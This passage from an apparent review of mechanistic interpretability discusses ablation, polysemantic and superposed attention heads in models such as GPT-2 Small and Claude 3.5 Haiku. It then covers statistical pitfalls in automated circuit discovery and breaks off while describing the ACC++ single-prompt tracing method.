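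The problem is worse when researchers keep a small circuit and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the circuit preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when all other activations were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were replaced with activations from another input. Setting activations to zero also removes the effect of components that suppress the prediction, which makes the circuit look more sufficient than it is.

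A small total effect is just as ambiguous. The component may be useless, later components may erase its output, or a backup may take over when it is ablated. Researchers can narrow this down by measuring the component's direct effect, then ablating it with later components held at their normal values, and finally ablating it while letting them respond. The difference between the last two results is the effect of the later components' response. Researchers still need to test smaller changes to the component's activity to tell whether that response also occurs in the normal run.

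A response that appears only after ablation on one set of prompts may occur without ablation on others. For example, if the name movers are inactive on some texts, the backups might produce the answer there. Researchers can test this by finding such texts and checking whether the backups are active on them and whether ablating the backups changes the answer.

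## Whether a head does the same job on every prompt

Researchers usually name an attention head after the task on which they found it. Name movers, for example, got their name from the indirect-object task, whose sentences make up a tiny share of ordinary text. On other text, the same head may do something unrelated, or the role it is named for may be one case of a more general role.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", found in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. On ordinary text, these heads also complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict numbers greater than an earlier one.

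The name "negative name movers" is too narrow for the GPT-2 Small heads that lower the logit of the right name in the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on general web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This usually improves the model's predictions, but in the indirect-object task the repeated token is the right answer.

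*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to the general practice of naming heads, because a list of separate names doesn't show how heads are related.

### What counts as one behaviour

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it has several unrelated behaviours and monosemantic if it has only one, as they do with neurons. Which of these a head is depends on how finely one divides behaviours. An induction head copies "Lovelace" after "Ada" and "Potter" after "Harry", using different features each time. A strict standard could count these as two behaviours, while a very loose one would say that every head just moves information to later positions. A workable standard, which induction meets, is that a head has one behaviour if a single rule, much shorter than a list of cases, predicts where it attends and what it copies on new prompts.

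Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for polysemantic heads throughout GPT-2 Small. They placed the outputs of a layer's twelve heads side by side in one long vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each feature's direction d then has one segment per head, and head k's share of the feature is

share = ‖d_k‖ / Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

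For each of the model's 144 heads, they read the ten features in which it had the largest share. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two things. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. They checked this one head without the autoencoder, using test sets for both tasks. On both, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

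The 90% figure is rough because a person had to judge whether ten features were related. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern at the wrong level of abstraction is easy to overlook in such a small sample.

Kissane and colleagues also found that two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small respond to different conditions. Head 5.5 attends to the induction target when only one earlier token matches, while head 5.1 mostly does so only when two or more match, as in "ABC … AB". In real text with these longer matches, they replaced the first "A" with a random token, leaving only a one-token match. The average attention of 5.1 to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 was still 0.43. If 5.1 were tested only on single-token matches, it would hardly look like an induction head.

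### Induction on rhymes

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for browsing what one head does over a broad sample of text, and used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The simplest case was the head that matches "gleam" with the line break after "dream". After the match, a "current token is a line break" feature at the attended position leads to a "say line break" feature in the output, as in ordinary induction. The head matches more loosely than an ordinary induction head, but it still follows one rule.

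The standard induction score misses this because it counts only attention that follows a literal repeat. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. Such heads were more common in the middle layers, while heads in early layers often matched only exact repeats.

### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic found an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attended from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them, and from the end of a split word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret"). These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

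As a check, they took the token pairs on which the head's output was largest and collected its query, key and output vectors for those pairs. They projected each set onto its principal components, the few directions along which the vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets.

Clusters like these are a useful hint, but they can mislead. If key vectors differ along a direction that no query uses, they form clusters even though the difference doesn't affect attention. The projection may also leave out the only directions that separate two behaviours. Clusters can also depend on the choice of text, and an ordinary induction head might show two if the sample contained only French poetry and Python code.

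The sample also includes only cases where the head was active, so it can't show limits on a behaviour, such as this head's cutoff after 1986. That cutoff is a reason not to merge years and split words into one rule about attending to the previous piece of a word, because that rule would also cover 1990.

### Different features, one template

The answer-selection head, which researchers first studied on multiple-choice questions, gave the opposite result. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud.

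Luger and colleagues then compared the features behind the head's attention on a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. The features differed each time. For example, the query-side feature for answering a multiple-choice question never occurs with the key-side feature for sentiment. But all three cases fit one template. The key side marks some content as relevant, the query side indicates that the model is about to produce content marked that way, and the head copies it.

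Luger and colleagues compared these features after applying the head's key weights, to find out whether the head treats them alike. As an invented example, suppose "correct answer" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "correct sentiment label" has (0, 1, 0) and "year" has (0, 0, 1), so all three are orthogonal in the residual stream. If the head's key matrix adds the first two coordinates and keeps the third, the keys are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The head's attention scores then can't distinguish the first two features from each other, but they can distinguish both from "year".

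In the real head, the features closest to "correct answer" after this step were mostly other kinds of relevant content, even though they were nearly orthogonal to it beforehand. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features with the strongest connections to a year feature were all about years.

This is better evidence of a shared behaviour than the resemblance between three examples, because it comes from the head's weights. It still depends on which features the researchers have and how they label them. Interference can also bring unrelated features close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one behaviour, but they examined only a handful of cases and lack a description precise enough to test on every example. "Relevant content" is so vague that few examples could contradict it.

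### The city that doesn't belong

The fourth head mostly attends between names of places and people. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids pairs that belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", where one of the cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to that city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

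In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. (Both of these figures are for queries and keys with the average over all countries or cities subtracted.) The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and softmax shifts their share of attention to the rest. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

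On ordinary text the rule was hard to recognise. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair behind the score was "Ivory Coast" on the query side and a Zambian feature on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a" (a case of K-composition).

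When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. The rule correctly predicts that Zambia gets less attention than most other countries, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast gets about three times as much as a typical one.

Researchers can use controlled prompts to establish a rule that nobody would notice by reading examples. But these prompts test only what the researchers chose to vary, so a result of 98% on sentences about cities doesn't show how much of the head's activity on ordinary text is related to this rule.

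### Removing everything except the proposed behaviour

McDougall and colleagues measured that share for the copy-suppression head. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, then checked how well the model's predictions survived. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. Averages replaced the rest. The share of the head's effect that this preserves is

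effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D_kept is the average divergence between the original predictions and those with only copy suppression left, and D_removed is the same for replacing the head's whole output with its average.

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Limiting only which tokens the head could copy from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and limiting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what it writes. On the 1% of text where the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

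This is much stronger evidence for one main behaviour than a set of matching examples. However, the intervention keeps the head's real attention weights on the selected tokens, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses each one. It also measures only the head's direct effect on the output. That covers most of what this head does, but an early head such as the line-width head affects the output mainly through later components. The method also needs a precise rule, which the answer-selection head doesn't have.

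### Splitting a head

Luger and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, a more direct test for polysemantic heads. For the line-width head, they would find weights for three new heads, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

Each of the three new heads would have its own softmax, so the split can work only if the behaviours don't compete for attention. For example, if two behaviours apply at the same position, each to a different token with a score of 5, and a sink has a score of 0, the original head gives each of the two tokens a weight of 0.50. After the split, each new head gives its own token a weight of 0.99, so the combined output is about twice as large. This should rarely be a problem for the line-width head, because its three behaviours start from different kinds of token.

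Even a successful split wouldn't prove that a head has several unrelated behaviours, because an induction head could also be split into a head for names and a head for code, though it does the same job on both. To be evidence of unrelated behaviours, the split would have to follow boundaries that the researchers had an independent reason to draw.

*Beyond Components* (2025) reports one partial version of this test. It divides head 9.6 in GPT-2, one of the name movers, along the singular directions of its weights. One direction separates people and things from actions, which suggests that even this well-known head combines several simpler functions.

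### Behaviours spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the proposal that a layer spreads a behaviour over several heads and uses the same head for several behaviours.

A head can have several behaviours without being in superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out. A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by using the outputs of other neurons. A head can write in a different direction for each behaviour, so later layers can distinguish the behaviours from that head's output alone.

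The idea of attention superposition comes from toy models at Anthropic, one of which fitted five behaviours into two heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains why it is difficult to fit several behaviours into fewer heads. A head's OV circuit receives only the attended token, so the head writes the same thing whichever later token attends to it. A model would therefore seem to need a separate head for each different prediction it makes from the same earlier token.

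Two heads can still produce three different predictions. In this invented example, the earlier token is A, and the model should predict P after X, Q after Y and R after Z. When head 1 attends to A, it adds 2 to the logit of P, −2 to that of Q and 1.5 to that of R. When head 2 attends to A, it adds −2, 2 and 1.5 to the same three logits.

| Current token | Heads that attend to A | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
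| X | Head 1 | **2** | −2 | 1.5 |
| Y | Head 2 | −2 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Z | Both | 0 | 0 | **3** |

Neither head has the job of predicting R. Someone who looked only at head 1 would see it attend to A from both X and Z and mainly promote P, which is the wrong prediction after Z.

### The evidence in language models

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer model. They trained a set of features that could move information between positions using any weighted combination of a layer's attention patterns, then a second set in which each feature could use only one head. Reaching the same accuracy took two to four times as many active features in the single-head set, and those features more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. Jermyn and colleagues called this a "moderate update" towards superposition.

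Single-head features might also do worse for other reasons. If a layer has several similar induction heads, single-head features need a separate copy for each. A weighted combination of heads can also subtract one attention pattern from another, which no single head can do. Many of the learned features did attend negatively to the previous token.

In a second experiment, an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on each layer separately. Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence that attention behaviours extend across layers. But much of the information in the residual stream at layer 4 is probably still there at layer 10, so a joint autoencoder could need fewer active features because it represents that information only once.

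He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which writes in a single direction and few of which are active at once. In Pythia-160M, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each small head's output. For about half of the small heads the answer was one, for a quarter it was two, and for the rest it was three or more. (Their main text says that about 25% are spread over several heads, which fits only those with three or more.)

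Many of these cases may be redundancy. One small head does induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two original induction heads. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard for superposition, requiring a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

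The best evidence that heads share a behaviour comes from a model with 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each layer's weights into simple parts that can span all its heads. In layer 1, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights were active on nearly every token, and together they favoured recent tokens in several heads. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts made little difference.

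The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which makes several heads attend to the last such token at various distances. Head 1 in that layer does both. It is the model's clearest previous-token head, yet only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. This layer therefore spreads some behaviours across several heads and combines several behaviours in one head. The researchers reserve the term "superposition" for layers with more behaviours than heads, so they don't use it here.

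### Heads that make sense only as a group

If behaviours are in superposition across a group of heads, one head's pattern could change from prompt to prompt for no apparent reason while the group follows one rule. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives preliminary evidence of this in a small trained model. The model's second-layer heads had the same average pattern, with about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token, but their patterns on a single sequence could be quite different. Their effects also weren't additive, which suggests the heads work together.

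*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests the idea on transformers for which the correct computation is known. They are trained on sequences generated by several independent processes, so a model has to keep a separate prediction for each process. The correct computation determines only the sum of the heads' outputs about each process. Some heads specialised in one process, some shared a process, and others contributed to several. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when the sum of their outputs matched the theory precisely.

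In such a model, a single head is the wrong unit to track across prompts. The small heads that He and colleagues describe are one alternative, but they can divide behaviours too finely. Each small head writes in only one direction, so the model needs many of them to copy any token by induction. He and colleagues found separate ones for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. These switch on and off with the subject of the prompt, even if the model uses the same induction rule throughout.

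## How to tell real dependence from incidental variation

If a researcher finds one circuit on prompts with common words and another on prompts with rare words, the model may use two mechanisms, or the method may be noisy. Automated circuit-finding methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, mostly attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. The methods estimate how much the model's output changes when an edge carries the activation from a different prompt, then keep the edges with the largest effects. The resulting circuit depends on the model, the prompts and every choice in the procedure.

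### Six sources of variation

Six things can change the circuit while the model's weights stay the same. To isolate the effect of one, researchers vary it, hold the other five fixed, and repeat the search.

| Source | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | Resample the dataset, or draw new prompts from the same generator |
| Wording | Paraphrase the prompts without changing the task or the answers |
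| Ablation | Switch between zero, mean and resample ablation, or vary the strength of the change |
| Threshold | Score the edges once, then apply several cutoffs |
| Random seed | Rerun with the same prompts and settings but a new seed |
| Approximation | Compare estimated edge scores with exact ones on the same prompts |

Approximation matters because an exact score requires a separate run of the model for every edge on every prompt. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs:

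effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is what the earlier component sends along the edge, z* is what it sends on the altered prompt, and ∇M is the gradient of the output score with respect to the later component's input. The estimate is accurate if the score changes linearly between z and z*, but it can be badly wrong if, for example, a softmax is close to its maximum. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

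Fixing the seed doesn't always remove randomness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs with identical seeds sometimes produced slightly different circuits, so it is worth running the same search twice before varying anything.

### How much two circuits overlap by chance

Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Suppose a model has N edges and each of two circuits keeps a random share p of them. On average, p²N edges are in both circuits and (2p − p²)N are in at least one, so

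expected Jaccard similarity ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two circuits keep random shares p and q of a model's edges, their Jaccard similarity by chance is about pq / (p + q − pq). This is 0.05 when both shares are 0.1 and 0.33 when both are 0.5. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for two small circuits but slightly below chance for two that each keep half the model. A difference in size also limits the maximum similarity. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 28 edges has a similarity of only 10/28 = 0.36.

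Circuits for quite different computations can easily share more edges than this chance baseline predicts, because circuit discovery discards edges that do nothing on any prompt and tends to keep those that are useful for many purposes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six models, the two rules used different computations, with copying relying on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Even so, the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard similarity of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone.

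Two circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, which gives a baseline for how similar we should expect two circuits to be when the mechanism is the same. The difference between this baseline and 0.21 is much better evidence of two mechanisms than either number alone.

### Overlap within and between conditions

In their main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for circuits that copy a repeated sequence of words. They varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They drew three sets of prompts for each condition and found a circuit for each set in five Pythia models.

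In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had a similarity of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Nearly half of a typical circuit's edges were missing from a circuit in another band, but almost all of this difference also appeared between circuits from the same band. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

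This gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, and the confidence interval excluded zero for each. Word frequency therefore affects which edges the method selects, although further tests found no reliable sign that it changes the computation.

Comparisons within a condition and comparisons between conditions must differ only in whether the condition changes. If researchers measure overlap within a condition by rerunning the search on the same prompts, but compare conditions using different prompts, the gap between the two overlaps includes the effect of sampling new prompts. Each search therefore needs its own sample of prompts, as in this experiment.

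### What resampling does to a circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures several of these sources of variation in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The paper applies edge attribution patching and its variants to three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

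When the effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small was computed exactly for every prompt in the indirect-object task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Nothing in the exact scores is estimated, so their variation is a kind of input dependence, not measurement error. An edge matters more for some pairs of original and altered prompts than for others. The extra variation with edge attribution patching comes from the approximation.

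Averaging over many prompts reduces incidental variation, but applying a cutoff to the averages can still produce different circuits from different samples of prompts. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 0.011 and 0.020, each with a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, and the cutoff is 0.010. With 100 prompts, each standard error is a tenth of the mean. The weaker edge's average falls below the cutoff in about 18% of samples, while the stronger edge's almost never does. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff will therefore change from sample to sample even if every score is fairly precise.

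Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how much circuits change in practice. They built 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and reran the whole search on each. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original prompts. The published mean similarities are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. These means cover different tasks because there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement, so the table averages only the five combinations of model and task that had all three. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

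| What changed | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is strange because it adds no new prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new prompts. A bootstrap sample acts like a smaller dataset because it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, but that hardly explains the difference in error, so something else about the runs may have differed. The low overlap partly reflects circuits that did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

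High overlap can also be misleading. For GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit, but the circuits reported for this model and task mostly had only one edge.

The choice of settings could matter even more than the sample. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two ways of finding a circuit for the year task gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a similarity of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly more accurate. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues altered prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, and the amount of noise affected which edges they found. The overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate noise level of about 0.2.

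They recommend that researchers bootstrap their prompts and report the average similarity between the resulting circuits, along with how much the circuit error varies. They also suggest testing other settings, disclosing when a mechanism appears only under some of them, and varying the strength of the intervention. Most of their evidence comes from one family of methods. Their measure also counts a change in a trivial edge the same as a change in an essential one, so circuits that look unstable could still share a stable core.

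### Keeping the edges that survive

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, looks for such a core by varying the threshold. The method starts from one single-prompt graph of the kind Ameisen and colleagues introduced. It prunes this graph under several settings and gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = number of settings that keep edge e / number of settings

The consensus circuit contains the edges with s(e) = 1. Other edges that survive at least half of the settings count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

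The settings must not be nested. If three settings keep edges {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, the consensus is {1, 2}, which is what the strictest setting keeps on its own. Parekh avoids this by using separate thresholds for nodes and edges and moving them in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another does the reverse.

Across nine such settings, pairs of pruned graphs had an average similarity of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges kept under any setting, but contained 81% and 89% of the total edge weight in the full graphs. These percentages are high partly because the thresholds remove weak edges and keep strong ones.

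Activation patching is a more independent check. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes kept under at least one setting. Nodes chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence moved the logits by only 1.6. This is oddly less than random nodes did, which casts some doubt on influence as a measure of importance.

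An edge that survives every threshold on one prompt can still be absent on the next. Edges can be counted the same way across samples of prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Requiring an edge to appear in all of them can be too strict, because if a model has two routes that do the same job and each search keeps only one, neither route may appear in every circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

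### A stable set of heads that was an artefact

Two circuits can connect the same heads in different ways, so comparing whole heads instead of edges might avoid the problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this on two versions of a transformer trained to predict the next step of a logical proof: an ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, reported that edge overlap was low, sometimes no better than chance, but the set of selected heads was stable.

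The revised version overturns the second result. Sheng and Fu had ranked heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and compared the top ten from each model. On examples that both models solved, the similarity was 0.67. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the similarity fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

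Suppose 100 heads are tied in both models and the program takes the first ten on its list. It picks the same ten for both models, so the similarity is 1 even if the models have nothing in common. If it picked ten at random for each model, p, the chance of picking a given head, would be 0.1 and the expected similarity would be about 0.05.

The result for edges was similar in both versions. Sheng and Fu grouped edges by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The similarity was 0.163, versus 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. This baseline is stricter than p / (2 − p) because it accounts for groups that score highly in any model.

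Repeated searches on the same model gave similarities of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 expected by chance for the sparse model. Chance similarity can be this high when there are few options, such as when each search picks ten groups out of eleven or twelve.

The selected parts can matter even when their overlap is at chance level. In a separate analysis of individual weights, which had no ties at the cutoff, the top ten heads overlapped hardly more than chance would predict (0.0059 against 0.0053). Yet removing the highest-ranked weights did more damage than removing matched random ones in 16 of 18 cases. Sheng and Fu advise researchers to report the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline, the threshold and the level at which they compare circuits.

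### Effects that cancel across positions

Most automated methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show how this can hide the most important edge:

| Edge | Effect at position 1 | Effect at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
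| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects but ranks last. Summing absolute values would rank it first, but many small effects can still outweigh one large one. For example, an edge with an effect of 1.5 at each of two positions has a higher total than an edge with an effect of 2 at one position and none at the other.

Both problems occur in practice. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Haklay and colleagues ranked edges once with cancellation and once without it. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, while rankings from different samples of prompts differed by 3.9%. For the second problem, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

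One method scores each edge separately at each position. It also needs edges between positions, which it scores by changing one query, key or value, recomputing the head's output with its softmax, and multiplying the change in output by the gradient. On the year task, circuits found this way matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Scores for separate positions are hard to average over prompts of different lengths, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written labels. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and effects within a span can still cancel because the method adds them up.

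Averaging an edge's effect across prompts can hide its dependence on the prompt, because opposite effects cancel. If an edge raises the right answer's logit by 2 on one kind of prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, its average effect is zero. Averaging absolute values would reveal the effect, but noise would also give edges with no effect a positive score. If such an edge's estimated scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its mean absolute score is about 0.8. Looking at each kind of prompt separately avoids both errors.

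### Correlations that reverse when groups are pooled

Pooling different kinds of prompt can also create a correlation or reverse one. Suppose a researcher measures two features on three prompts from each of two templates:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Template B | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each template, one feature falls linearly as the other rises, so their correlation is −1. Across all six prompts, the correlation is +0.81 because both features are more active on template B. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A shared domain such as code can make independent features look associated in the same way.

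Bayat Makou and colleagues found the problem throughout their own data when they pooled models of different sizes. In the pooled data, the share of a circuit's edges that appeared in every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of the model's edges that were in the circuit. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01. They compared 80 pairs of measures, one describing a circuit's structure and the other its performance, and in 47 of them a correlation in the pooled data disappeared or reversed within models. The within-model figures are imprecise because there were only 15 circuits per model, but the 0.96 correlation clearly reflected differences between models more than differences among the circuits of any one model.

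Researchers can remedy this by calculating the correlation within each group before averaging, and reporting the pooled figure alongside it. This works only if they know the groups. The same reversal can go unnoticed if the prompts cover several subjects or come from several templates that nobody recorded.

### Controls

Matched prompts change one factor and keep everything else the same. Rare words, for example, tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words that the tokenizer leaves whole, and gave every frequency band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words per band. They also had to drop the rarest band from the main comparison because only 97 of its words qualified, though any effect of rarity might have been strongest there. Matching can't remove every difference, since rare and common words also appear alongside different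 words.

Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs of the same size tests whether it does better than an arbitrary set of that many edges. In the copying experiment, each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random subgraphs. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because randomly chosen edges rarely form a connected path from input to output. Random subgraphs matched to the circuit by layer and component type are a harder comparison.

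Held-out prompts guard against edges that a circuit-finding method kept because they happened to help on the prompts it searched. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided each set of 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for finding circuits, 225 for choosing the threshold and 225 for testing. They chose each model's threshold on the mixed control condition and used it for every band, so that the threshold couldn't favour any one band.

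Researchers can use a second ablation method to test whether a result depends on the first, but only if they compare the two directly. On a subject-verb agreement task, circuits in Pythia-410M were more accurate on their own frequency band by 0.019 under resample ablation, which was statistically significant, and by 0.002 under zero ablation, which was not. This doesn't show that the first result was an artefact, because the difference between the two ablations was not significant either (p = 0.22). Zero ablation had also reduced the circuits' accuracy to 0.35, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

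When a comparison finds no difference, a positive control shows whether it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the task with two rules as a positive control. Before searching for circuits, they removed either the attention heads or the MLP layers from the last three of each model's four layers, and checked that each removal damaged only one of the rules. Of ten models, seven learned both rules and six passed this check. In all six, the search found circuits that worked on their own rule but transferred poorly to the other. This was a large difference in a tiny model, so it doesn't show that the same tests would detect a subtle difference in a language model.

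A power calculation estimates how small a difference a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference δ between two conditions at the usual 5% level, the number of independent measurements needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation within a condition. If σ is 0.02, a difference of 0.04 needs about 4 measurements per condition and a difference of 0.02 needs about 16. Pairs of circuits don't count as independent measurements, because each circuit belongs to several pairs.

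Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits work better on their own frequency band. They calculated that the test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. For comparing edges, they recommend at least five circuits per condition in models with a billion parameters or more. They used three because finding 75 circuits and choosing the thresholds had already taken about 736 GPU hours.

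## Whether a task has one circuit or many

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and found that prompts for the same task can use different mechanisms. A circuit averaged over many prompts may therefore be a blend of several, although researchers often write about "the" indirect-object circuit or "the" induction circuit as if a model solved every prompt of a task in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, which suggests that many of the differences between circuits don't affect what the model computes.

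### How ACC++ traces a single prompt

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++ (for "attention-causal communication"), needs only one run on one prompt, whereas some methods average over many pairs of prompts. For each relevant attention head, it finds a small set of earlier outputs without which the head would not have attended where it did.

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight, i on the query side and s on the key side.
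2. Write the residual stream at i as the sum of what the embedding and each earlier head and MLP layer put there. Call the output of component m oₘ.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix, W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ. Each k pairs a query-side direction uₖ with a key-side direction vₖ.
4. Treat every combination of a component m and a direction k as a candidate signal. It adds cⱼ = σₖ (oₘ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ) / √d to the score of each position j. Over all candidates, these contributions add up exactly to the head's scores.
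5. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight on s.
6. Remove the candidates one by one, starting with the largest estimate, and recompute the softmax each time. Stop when the weight on s falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.

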